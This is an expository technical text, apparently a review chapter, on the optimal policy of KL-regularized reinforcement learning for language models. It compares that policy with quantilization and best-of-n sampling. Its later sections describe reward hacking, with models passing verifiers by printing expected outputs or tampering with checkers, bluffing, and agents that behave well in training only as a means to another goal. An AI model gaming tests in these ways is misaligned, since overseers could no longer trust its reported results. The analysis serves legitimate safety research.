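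For a language model p is rarely exactly zero, but very small values behave similarly. With p fixed, μ goes to 1 as β goes to zero, but with β fixed, μ goes to 0 as p does. μ is about one half when p is roughly e^(−1/β). At β = 0.1 that is about 1 in 22,000, a realistic success rate for a hard mathematics problem. On any harder problem, the ideal policy for that β still fails most of the time.

With graded rewards, the limit is instead the reference conditioned on earning the highest available reward, M. Dividing all the weights by e^(M/β) gives top-scoring responses a weight of 1 and a response with any lower reward r a weight of e^(−(M − r)/β), which goes to 0 as β shrinks. Dymetman shows that this limit holds in the same senses as the one for pass-or-fail rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same limit for learned reward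 models and places practical training from human feedback between it and an unchanged reference.

A learned reward model's scores have many decimal places, so exact ties are unlikely and the highest reward may belong to just one response. Verifiable rewards can have the same problem if the developer adds a small bonus. Suppose y3 in the toy case earns 1.01 instead of 1, perhaps for neater formatting. Its share of the successes rises from 36% to 42% at β = 0.04, but to 99.99% at β = 0.001. A coefficient that is harmless for pure pass-or-fail rewards can remove almost all variety among the successes when their rewards differ by just 0.01.

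### The argument that the objective is designed to collapse

In mode collapse, a model's output concentrates on one or a few kinds of response. Although researchers often blame imperfect optimization, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode collapse would happen even with unlimited compute and perfect optimization, because the optimal policy is itself concentrated. They start from the odds of response y1 over response y2 under the tilted policy, which equal the odds under the reference times exp( (r(y1) − r(y2)) / β ).

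With graded rewards, a small β turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. When two responses have equal rewards, their relative odds are the same as under the reference at every β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to common correct ones. In a simulation with two equally correct answers, one 15 times as likely as the other under the reference, the trained policy kept that preference.

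When one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favors. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference, while a rarer one has reward 1 and log-probability −5.95. The two become equally likely when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. When they optimized policies with β on either side of that value, the favored answer switched between β = 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted.

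The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), attributes diversity collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used." *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to claim the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. Both derive their conclusions from the same formula. The guarantee of nonzero probability has little practical value, because no one will ever sample a response with probability 10^-43.

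The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues is convincing for graded rewards and a small β. For equal rewards, whether it holds depends on what counts as collapse. They call a policy multimodal only if all its high-reward responses have high probability, and the conditioned reference fails that standard whenever the reference gives some correct responses much higher probability than others. But the policy hasn't collapsed relative to the reference. *SAGE* (2026) similarly describes the tilt as neglecting rare correct responses, though the tilt raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, μ/p. When p = 0.001 and β = 0.04, even the rarest correct response becomes about a thousand times more likely.

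Researchers measure coverage with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. For a single prompt, it equals 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with a verifier raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. The ideal policy cannot show this drop on a training prompt. Its success rate μ is higher than the base model's rate p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so its pass@k is higher at every k. A drop on training prompts must therefore come from training that misses the optimum. The formula doesn't predict what happens on new prompts, because it doesn't describe how a network generalizes.

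*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected reward itself and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. But with pass-or-fail rewards, all policies that never fail have the same expected reward, so any tendency to concentrate on fewer answers must come from the updates.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward that would make the good responses equally likely. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks the good response z with the highest probability under the reference, and gives every other good response y the reward r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ). The added term exactly cancels the differences in reference probability among the good responses. In the toy case at β = 0.1, y2 keeps its reward of 1, while y3 receives 1.02 and y1 receives 1.08, and each ends up with a third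 of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improves quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.

The exact optimum for this reward would work less well for language than for a five-response example. A verifier that checks only the final answer passes any text that ends correctly, even if it contains long stretches of nonsense, and there are far more such texts than clear solutions. The optimum would give them all equal probability, so most of its output would be nonsense. The actual algorithm applies the bonus only to responses sampled during training, which start out fluent, and this probably limits the problem. But the reference's unequal odds also keep the conditioned reference readable, so a method that removes them needs another way to recognize bad text.

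### Rewarding at least one success in k attempts

Pass@k can also serve as the training objective. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, replace the expected reward with pass@k, keep the KL penalty, and solve for the optimal policy. The cost function κ provides a short derivation. Pass@k depends on a policy only through μ, and the cheapest policy at any given μ is μ S + (1 − μ) F, so it only remains to choose the μ that maximizes

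1 − (1 − μ)^k − β κ(μ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

k (1 − μ)^(k−1) = β [ log( μ / (1 − μ) ) − log( p / (1 − p) ) ].

The left side falls as μ rises and the right side increases, so there is exactly one solution. Comparing it with the log-odds formula for ordinary training shows that the optimum is the same tilted policy with a different coefficient:

β_eff = β / ( k (1 − μ)^(k−1) ).

On an easy prompt μ is high, so (1 − μ)^(k−1) is tiny and β_eff is large, which holds the policy close to the reference. An additional success there adds almost nothing to the chance that one of k attempts passes. On a very hard prompt β_eff can fall as low as β/k. Solving the equation numerically for β = 0.1 gives these values:

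| p | μ, ordinary objective | μ, pass@8 objective | β_eff for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.23 | 0.079 |

The pass@8 objective increases the pressure only on prompts that the reference solves less than about once in 64,000 attempts, and reduces it on all others, drastically on easy ones. The low success rates matter less than they appear to, because eight attempts at μ = 0.56 produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. But they mean that a small β no longer brings the policy close to the conditioned reference. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.001, the pass@8 optimum still succeeds on only 72% of attempts.

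Matrenok and colleagues say the result explains why training on pass@k reduces sharpening, their word for concentrating probability on solutions the model already finds easily. At the exact optimum, however, the relative probabilities of the successes are the same for every k. The pass@k policy is more varied only because it keeps more probability on failures. If training on pass@k also yields a wider range of correct solutions, that is probably because it puts less pressure on easy prompts, so an imperfect optimizer has less opportunity to narrow the range.

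The equivalence removes the need to score responses in groups of k. Matrenok and colleagues estimate p once for each prompt from samples of the reference, then solve for μ and train in the ordinary way with β_eff as the coefficient. In experiments on mathematics and code, their method performed as well as one that optimizes pass@k directly, and it generated far fewer responses. With graded rewards, the objective becomes the expected best score among k responses, and no single coefficient per prompt is enough. The ordinary objective then reproduces the optimum only if the rewards are first transformed in a way that depends on the distribution of the optimal policy's scores.

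## Comparison with quantilization and best-of-n sampling

When the reward is pass or fail, quantilization and best-of-n sampling, two other methods of improving on a reference policy, produce the same kind of policy as the KL penalty. Quantilization has a proven limit on unforeseen harm, so the reference policy conditioned on success has one too. When rewards are graded, the methods can give very different results.

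### Quantilizers and their cost bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization as a safer alternative to maximizing an objective that leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead takes a random action from the best fraction q of some distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For a language model, the natural distribution is the reference policy.

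To define a q-quantilizer, rank the responses by reward and let M be the lowest threshold such that responses scoring above it have total reference probability at most q. Then

Q_q(y) = π_ref(y) / q if r(y) > M, and 0 if r(y) < M.

Responses that score exactly M share the remaining probability. Taylor's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remainder among the tied responses in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. The proportional rule matters for pass-or-fail rewards, because all successes tie, as do all failures.

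Suppose the five responses in the toy case had distinct rewards, with y1 the best and y2 second. A 20% quantilizer would take all of y1's reference probability of 0.10 and 0.10 of y2's 0.22. Dividing by 0.2 gives each a probability of one half. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the reference policy, and at q = 0.1 or below it always returns y1.

No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Above the threshold the factor is exactly 1/q. At the threshold it is no larger, because the tied responses have at least as much reference probability as the part of the top fraction they fill. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then

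Σ Q_q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ ( π_ref(y) / q ) c(y) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the reference).

A 10% quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the reference's expected cost, and a 1% quantilizer at most a hundred times. The proof does not depend on what the cost is, so the bound covers harms nobody anticipated.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected reward among all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's for every non-negative cost function. If the cost is 1 for a single response y* and 0 for everything else, this condition on a policy π becomes π(y*) ≤ π_ref(y*)/q. Since y* could be any response, bounding every possible cost is equivalent to capping every probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) at 1/q. Expected reward under this cap is highest when the policy raises the best response to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities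 sum to 1, which gives the q-quantilizer.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates the theorem as a worst-case guarantee. True performance is the explicit reward plus a hidden reward that is never positive and averages at least −k under the reference. A q-quantilizer's true performance is then at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. No strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer, and a strategy that can take an action the reference never takes has no guarantee.

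The guarantee depends on the hidden reward having an upper limit. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, Carey shows that either pure maximization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. Large hidden gains in the reference policy may offset its large hidden losses, and a quantilizer can drop the gains while keeping the losses. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that neither gains nor losses are limited in fully general autonomous tasks, because even ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects.

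Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, based on the game Video Pinball, an agent could raise its score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learner earned a high explicit reward and a low true one, and the quantilizers outperformed it. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 1% quantilizer was substantially better at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated quantilizers, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that a guarantee about the exact policy is weak evidence about a trained one.

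### One family of policies for pass-or-fail rewards

A pass-or-fail reward ranks all the successes first and all the failures second. If q is larger than p, every success fits within the top fraction and its probability becomes π_ref(y)/q. The failures share the remainder in proportion to the reference. The quantilizer thus has success rate μ = p/q and equals μ S + (1 − μ) F, which is also the form of the tilted policy. Setting p/q equal to the tilted policy's success rate gives

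q = p + (1 − p) e^(−1/β).

With p = 0.5 and β = 0.5, q is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135, or about 0.568, and μ is 0.5/0.568, or about 0.881. The log-odds formula gives the same answer, since it turns even odds into e² to 1.

As β goes to zero, q falls to p and the policy becomes the reference conditioned on success. Reducing q below p changes nothing if ties are broken proportionally, because the threshold then lies among the successes, which are all tied, and the result is always S. With arbitrary tie-breaking, a 10% quantilizer in the toy case could return y1 every time, making it ten times as likely as under the reference. Proportional tie-breaking limits this factor to two.

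The matching q is also the fraction of draws that rejection sampling keeps when it samples from the tilted policy. In the toy case at β = 1, that was 68%.

The equivalence holds separately for each prompt. Training normally uses a single β for all prompts, so the corresponding q depends on how hard each prompt is. The table compares this fixed-β policy with a fixed 10% quantilizer. The cost factor is the most that each policy can multiply the reference policy's expected cost.

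| p | q matching β = 0.1 | μ at β = 0.1 | Cost factor at β = 0.1 | μ, 10% quantilizer | Cost factor, 10% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50002 | 0.99995 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.00105 | 0.957 | 957 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000046 | 0.022 | 21,552 | 0.00001 | 10 |

A fixed q caps the risk at the same level on every prompt, which leaves the success rate low on hard ones. A fixed β allows more risk on harder prompts, up to a limit of e^(1/β). That limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.04, so only the 1/p limit matters at practical coefficients.

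Carey's guarantee also shows how far to optimize on a given prompt. For q between p and 1, expected reward is p/q, and subtracting the worst-case hidden harm k/q leaves a guaranteed performance of (p − k)/q. If p is greater than k, this increases as q falls, so the conditioned reference (q = p) has the best guarantee. If p is less than k, the unchanged reference (q = 1) has the best guarantee, and if p = k, every q gives the same one. Suppose the reference's hidden harm averages at most 0.01 per response, on a scale where a success is worth 1. Conditioning fully on success is then best when the reference succeeds more than 1% of the time, and training on prompts where it succeeds less often lowers the guaranteed performance. This calculation is cautious because it assumes that a single response can do unlimited damage.

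### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling requires no training. It draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. With a pass-or-fail reward, its success rate is the reference's pass@n, μ = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Returned successes are distributed as S and returned failures as F, so the policy is again μ S + (1 − μ) F. For any one prompt, it is therefore both a tilted policy and a quantilizer. With p = 0.5 and n = 4, the success rate is 0.94, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.53 or a tilted policy with β = 0.37.

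The expected cost of best-of-n is at most n times the reference policy's, even with graded rewards. This is because best-of-n can return a response y only if y appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n π_ref(y). A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound and, by the optimality theorem, at least as high an expected reward. When p = 0.1, a 10% quantilizer always succeeds, while best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time. The expected cost of best-of-10 is then at most 6.5 times the reference's, rather than 10 times, because no response becomes more than 6.5 times as likely.

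LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes a quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. With a language model, however, one can approximate a quantilizer fairly easily, unless q is very small, by drawing a large batch of responses, scoring them, and picking at random from the top fraction q.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared PPO, GRPO and best-of-n with the highest expected reward possible at each KL divergence, and best-of-n came close to that frontier. For a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier, because no policy with the same success rate has a smaller KL divergence from the reference. Over many prompts, best-of-n is only approximately on the frontier, because the frontier requires the same β for every prompt. Best-of-4, for example, corresponds to β = 0.37 when the reference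 policy's success rate p is 0.5 and to β = 0.72 when p is 0.001.

The same paper proves that the tilted policy's expected reward exceeds the reference policy's by β times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. This contradicts the claim that the best possible reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, the pattern Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained.

### Easy problems, hard problems and repeated episodes

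The conditioned reference makes every success exactly 1/p times as likely, so its expected cost is at most 1/p times the reference's. For the probability of a particular harm, the bound follows directly from the definition of conditional probability:

P(harm | success) = P(harm and success) / p ≤ P(harm) / p.

Suppose the reference deletes a user's files in one response out of 100,000. If it solves the task half the time, the conditioned reference deletes files in at most one response out of 50,000, which is reassuring if the original rate was acceptable. If the reference solves the task once in a thousand attempts, the bound rises to one response in a hundred. When success is as rare as the harm, or rarer, the bound is at least 1 and excludes nothing.

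These are upper limits, which the conditioned reference reaches only if every file-deleting response passes the verifier. They don't measure how often bad responses pass.

The bound applies to a complete response of any length, because the reward and the conditioning both apply to the whole text. It weakens quickly over many separate episodes if the harm depends on their combined results. With p = 0.5, conditioning can make a given response twice as likely in each episode, so over 20 independent episodes it can make a given sequence of responses about a million (2^20) times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

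If the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each episode, the expected total is at most twice what it would be under the reference, because this bound holds for each episode. The factor of two compounds only when a harm arises from a combination of episodes, such as 20 individually harmless code changes that together open a security hole. If the reference would produce that exact combination once in a billion runs, the conditioned reference could produce it about once in a thousand.

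Treating all 20 episodes as one decision avoids the compounding but loses most of the benefit. If we rank whole runs by their number of successes and sample from the top half, no run becomes more than twice as likely, but the average number of successes rises only from 10 to about 11.8 out of 20. Conditioning each episode on success gives 20 out of 20, but it makes the all-success runs about a million times more likely.

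### A capped ratio and an average log-ratio

With graded rewards, the tilted policy and the quantilizer are no longer equivalent. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 100, perhaps because of a bug in the scoring program, and all other responses have rewards between 0 and 1. At β = 5, the high-reward response has weight 0.000001 × e^20, or about 485. The others together have a weight of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. The tilted policy therefore returns the high-reward response at least 99.7% of the time.

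If the reference policy returns an output 0.0001% of the time, a 10% quantilizer returns it at most 0.001% of the time, because quantilizing at 10% multiplies any output's probability by at most ten. Best-of-10 sampling has the same limit.

The KL coefficient in this example, β = 5, is not small by ordinary standards. The tilted policy returns one response almost every time, but it changes the odds between any two of the others by at most 22% relative to the reference. The probability of that one response also rises sharply with its reward. If the reward were 50 instead of 100, the policy would return that response only about 2% of the time.

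A quantilizer caps the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) for every response, while reverse KL to the reference averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own responses. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a cap of 1/q on the ratio limits the divergence to log(1/q) nats, but a limit on the divergence does not cap the ratio. For example, a divergence limit of log 2 (about 0.69 nats) lets a policy raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 6.8%, whereas a cap of 2 on the ratio would hold it to two in a million.

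The conditioned reference gives every response it can produce 1/p times its probability under the reference policy, so the average log-ratio and the largest one are both −log p. A KL penalty can therefore match a quantilizer's guarantee when the reward is pass or fail.

Replacing a graded reward with a threshold restores the equivalence. If any reward above 0.9 counts as a pass, the response with reward 100 has no advantage over one with reward 0.95, and with a small β the tilted policy is close to the reference conditioned on passing. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* made a similar point about paying teachers by their students' test scores. If teachers got a bonus for reaching a cutoff, good teachers who expected to reach it would have no reason to teach to the test.

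The reply in the same discussion was that quantilization means choosing at random among teachers above the cutoff, and that it helps only if the original pool contains a limited amount of faked performance. People who respond to incentives may all exploit the metric as far as they can. Likewise, for a language model, the threshold gives the bound only if outputs above it are sampled in proportion to their probability under the reference policy.

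### Heavy-tailed reward error

The outlier example is a simple case of a more general problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. They ask whether a KL penalty ensures that increasing U also increases V. The answer depends on how often X is extremely large. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

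Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Their construction raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c and a very large t. This adds about c or more to the expected reward, but the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows.

For example, suppose the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1 million, this probability is 10^-18. A policy that raises it to one in 100,000 gains at least about 10 in expected reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of roughly 0.0003 nats. The policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so the average true value hardly changes if the true value is not heavy-tailed. A quantilizer could not make this change unless q were about 10^-13 or smaller, because some probabilities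 are multiplied by 10^13.

In this situation the tilted policy doesn't exist, because Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β. The objective also has no maximum, so Kwa and colleagues describe their policies as one family of high-scoring policies, not as the optimum, and say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true value might also increase. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because a policy could then exploit the reward more extremely by letting the quality of its other responses fall.

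Light-tailed error gives a better result. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the tilted policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This result requires independence. In one counterexample, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is large when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, but extremely high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for high scores brings the average true value back to zero.

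Selecting only responses that score above a threshold is quantilization, with q equal to the chance that a response from the reference policy exceeds the threshold. The result again depends on whether the error has a heavy or light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to the reference policy's average, because the highest scores are almost all due to error. Quantilization limits the damage at any fixed q, but it can't select for quality when the highest scores contain no information about it.

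Kwa and colleagues tested whether actual reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They used two models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case was also consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, though they tested only two models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

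Bounded rewards rule out the heavy-tailed case. With rewards of 0 and 1, training can't multiply a response's probability by more than e^(1/β), however rare the response is. Kwa and colleagues warn, however, that bounding a reward can itself distort the goal. For example, a trading program rewarded on clipped profits would be penalized no more for a catastrophic loss than for a moderate one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* treats the less extreme case of ordinary proxy error, and proves that the result of training departs further from the ideal as the error grows and as the KL penalty weakens, and that averaging several reward models reduces the problem.

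### How far a KL penalty amounts to quantilization

In online discussions of AI safety, some writers describe a KL penalty as "basically" quantilization, because both methods start from a reasonably safe distribution and limit how far they optimize. On this account, developers arrived at quantilization by accident, since they added the penalty to keep text from degenerating. Others reply that the important part of Taylor's work is the optimality theorem, not staying close to a safe policy. The theorem identifies the best policy when one knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it is low under the reference policy. KL-regularized training is optimal in a different sense, because it maximizes reward for a given average log-ratio.

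For pass-or-fail rewards, the first view is right about the exact optimum. The theorem also applies, because the tilted policy is a quantilizer on each prompt and so has the highest success rate of any policy with the same cost bound. For graded rewards, the second view is right, and the outlier example shows how large the difference can be.

Even with pass-or-fail rewards, setting a KL penalty differs from deciding how much risk to accept. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilization because pushing its risk parameter further seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A developer who sets β to 0.04 has in effect pushed the risk parameter to its limit on every prompt that the reference policy solves with any regularity. The verifier and the difficulty of the problem then determine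 the cost bound, which the developer may never have estimated.

Another worry in the discussions is that repeated training rounds, each penalized for moving away from the previous round's policy, would destroy the guarantee. For the exact optimum, m rounds with coefficient β are equivalent to one round with coefficient β/m, because the exponential weights multiply. This is a serious problem with graded rewards. In the outlier example, one round at β = 50 makes the odd response about seven times as likely, but ten rounds give it a probability of at least 99.7%. With a pass-or-fail reward and the same verifier throughout, further rounds only bring the policy closer to the conditioned reference, and no response becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was under the original reference.

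### The conditioned reference as a satisficer

MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough instead of the best one. Satisficing doesn't specify how to choose among acceptable actions. Conditioning the reference policy on success settles this by keeping the relative probabilities of successful actions unchanged.

This holds only if each response either always passes or always fails. Suppose a program's tests are unreliable, so that one solution passes 99% of the time and another 90%. Their expected rewards are then 0.99 and 0.90 rather than 0 or 1. The tilted policy multiplies the odds in favor of the more reliable solution by 9.5 at β = 0.04 and by about 8,100 at β = 0.01, whereas conditioning on passing would multiply them by only 1.1. With a small β, training would therefore strongly favor the response most likely to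 pass, much as plain reward maximization does.

A standard objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since delegating to one can be an excellent way to reach the threshold. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if its base distribution makes such delegation rare. *Embedded Agency* is less confident, noting that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in any new agents it builds. For the conditioned reference, a partial answer is that conditioning makes any response at most 1/p times as likely, where p is the reference's probability of success. If the reference would delegate in one response out of a million, the conditioned reference does so at most twice in a million when p = 0.5. But if the reference solves a problem only once in a million attempts, delegation could account for every success.

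## What the policy inherits when some successes are bad

A verifier can pass a response that fails the intended task. For example, a program can recognize the test inputs and print the expected outputs without solving the problem. Here an exploit is a response that passes without doing the task, and an honest success is one that passes by doing it. Conditioning the reference policy on passing keeps the ratio of exploits to honest successes the same as in the original policy.

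### The exploit share

Suppose the reference solves a task honestly in 2% of its responses and passes by an exploit in another 0.5%, so that p = 0.025. By Bayes' rule,

P(exploit | pass) = P(exploit and pass) / P(pass) = 0.005 / 0.025 = 0.2.

The reference policy conditioned on success therefore produces an exploit one time in five. Tilting multiplies the probability of every success by the same factor, so exploits make up 20% of the tilted policy's successes at any β.

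| Policy | Honest successes | Exploits | Failures | Exploit share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.0% | 0.5% | 97.5% | 20% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 5.2% | 1.3% | 93.5% | 20% |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 46.7% | 11.7% | 41.7% | 20% |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Conditioned reference | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Exploits and honest successes both become 40 times as common as under the reference policy, so the ratio between them stays the same. This factor of 40 is 1/p, the most by which conditioning can multiply the probability of any harm. If a developer notices the exploits and raises β, exploits and honest solutions both become less common by the same proportion.

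Conditioning on success preserves the ratio of successful exploits to honest successes, but it can increase the share of responses that attempt an exploit. Suppose the reference tries an exploit in 1% of its responses and half of these attempts pass, while about 2% of its honest attempts pass. Conditioning then raises exploit attempts from 1% of responses to about 20%, because they are much more likely to pass than honest attempts. Someone reading the model's reasoning would see a large increase in cheating.

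### Why harder tasks can raise the share

Conditioning the reference policy on success keeps only its successes, and exploits make up e/(e + h) of them, where h is the reference's rate of honest success and e is its rate of successful exploits. An exploit such as printing the expected outputs takes about the same effort however hard the problem is, so e may stay roughly constant as problems get harder and h falls. If e is 0.5%, the share of exploits is 1% when h is 50%, 20% when h is 2%, 83% when h is 0.1%, and 100% when the task is impossible to solve honestly.

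Experiments on bluffing fit this pattern. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that when certain claims are rewarded whether or not they are true, models bluff less if they are better at producing certificates that a program can check. It also cites work in which coding agents given impossible tasks often exploited the tests, and an older, opposite result in which more capable policies exploited a misspecified reward more. Both results are possible because capability can raise h, e or both.

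The exploit share of successes stays constant only within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has h = 50%, another has h = 0.1%, and both have e = 0.5%. If we sample the reference equally on both, 2% of all successes are exploits, because nearly all successes come from the easy prompt. The conditioned reference always succeeds on both prompts, so its pooled share is the average of 1% and 83%, or 42%. Someone who tracked only the pooled share would conclude that training had amplified cheating.

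Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, prove that the share on each prompt is the same at every β and use this as a null model for real training. Under this null model, the pooled share in their small test environment would rise by 5.7 percentage points. They describe the literature as divided between studies in which models inherit exploits and studies in which training amplifies them. As evidence for inheritance, they cite a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that the trained model produces.

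### Trained models that leave the inherited proportions

If the verifier accepts every correct response, the formula gives the tilted policy a probability μh/p of being honestly correct. Since μ is at least p, this is never below h, the reference's own rate. Ideal training with a pass-or-fail reward therefore can't make a model less accurate on its training prompts, however many wrong answers the verifier accepts. If accuracy on those prompts does fall, training has left the ideal family of policies.

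*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a language model whose reward rose during training while its correctness fell. The paper explains how this can happen under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the successes, which pushes that share up. An update that favors correct responses over failures may also favor exploits over correct responses, or the reverse. The exploit share grows whenever the sum of these two effects is positive.

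Li and colleagues measured spillover between prompts. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, without a KL penalty, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every response exactly. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, the exploit. Before training, exploits made up 12.8% of successes. After training, their share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own exploit, but averaged 16.0% when all 64 problems shared the same one.

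Because all the problems adjust the same parameters, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on every problem, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems on which the same wrong answer was accepted no longer mattered.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Across ten runs with the shared wrong answer, the final share ranged from 2% to 56%, and at a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by an average of 60 percentage points. The inherited share is therefore a good baseline for detecting change, but it can't be used to predict the final share reliably when training is unregularized.

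Li and colleagues compared pairs of verifier fixes that removed equally many errors, and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 points depending on which errors were fixed. They recommend looking first for accepted wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts. Finding these requires recording whether each answer is correct as well as whether it passed. *Countdown-Code* describes a test environment that provides both, where a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks it.

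### The conditioning hypothesis

The tilted-policy formula covers only prompts scored during training. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider whether the same description holds for everything a fine-tuned model does. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that infers what situation could have produced the text so far and continues it accordingly. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves this predictor in place and conditions it on something that earns high reward. They worry that training could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, or some other goal, and may behave well in training only as a means to that goal.

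A conditioned predictor and a goal-directed agent could perform equally well in training but would differ in unfamiliar situations. The predictor would write what the pretrained model expects under the condition, while the agent would keep pursuing its goal. If training produces a conditioned predictor, developers can make the model safer by choosing a safe condition, such as text by a careful human expert. If it doesn't, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to think that changing the condition would help.

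Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't be sure which condition training produces. Rewarding helpfulness might produce the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful," since both fit the same rewards. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that one can condition only on observations. A camera that shows a diamond in a vault is evidence that the diamond is there, but a thief could have put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, passing a verifier is evidence that a response is correct, but an incorrect response could also pass.

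It is also uncertain whether the condition applies to each response separately. Suppose 1% of the reference's responses imitate authors who exploit tests and pass 50% of the time, and 99% imitate honest authors who pass 2% of the time. Conditioning one response on passing raises the exploiters' share to 20%. If we instead conditioned on the same author passing three tasks, the odds that the author is an exploiter would rise by a factor of 25 with each pass, from 1:99 to about 158:1. The KL-regularized optimum treats prompts separately, so it gives 20%. A network that learned a single disposition for all prompts could end up much closer to the three-task result.

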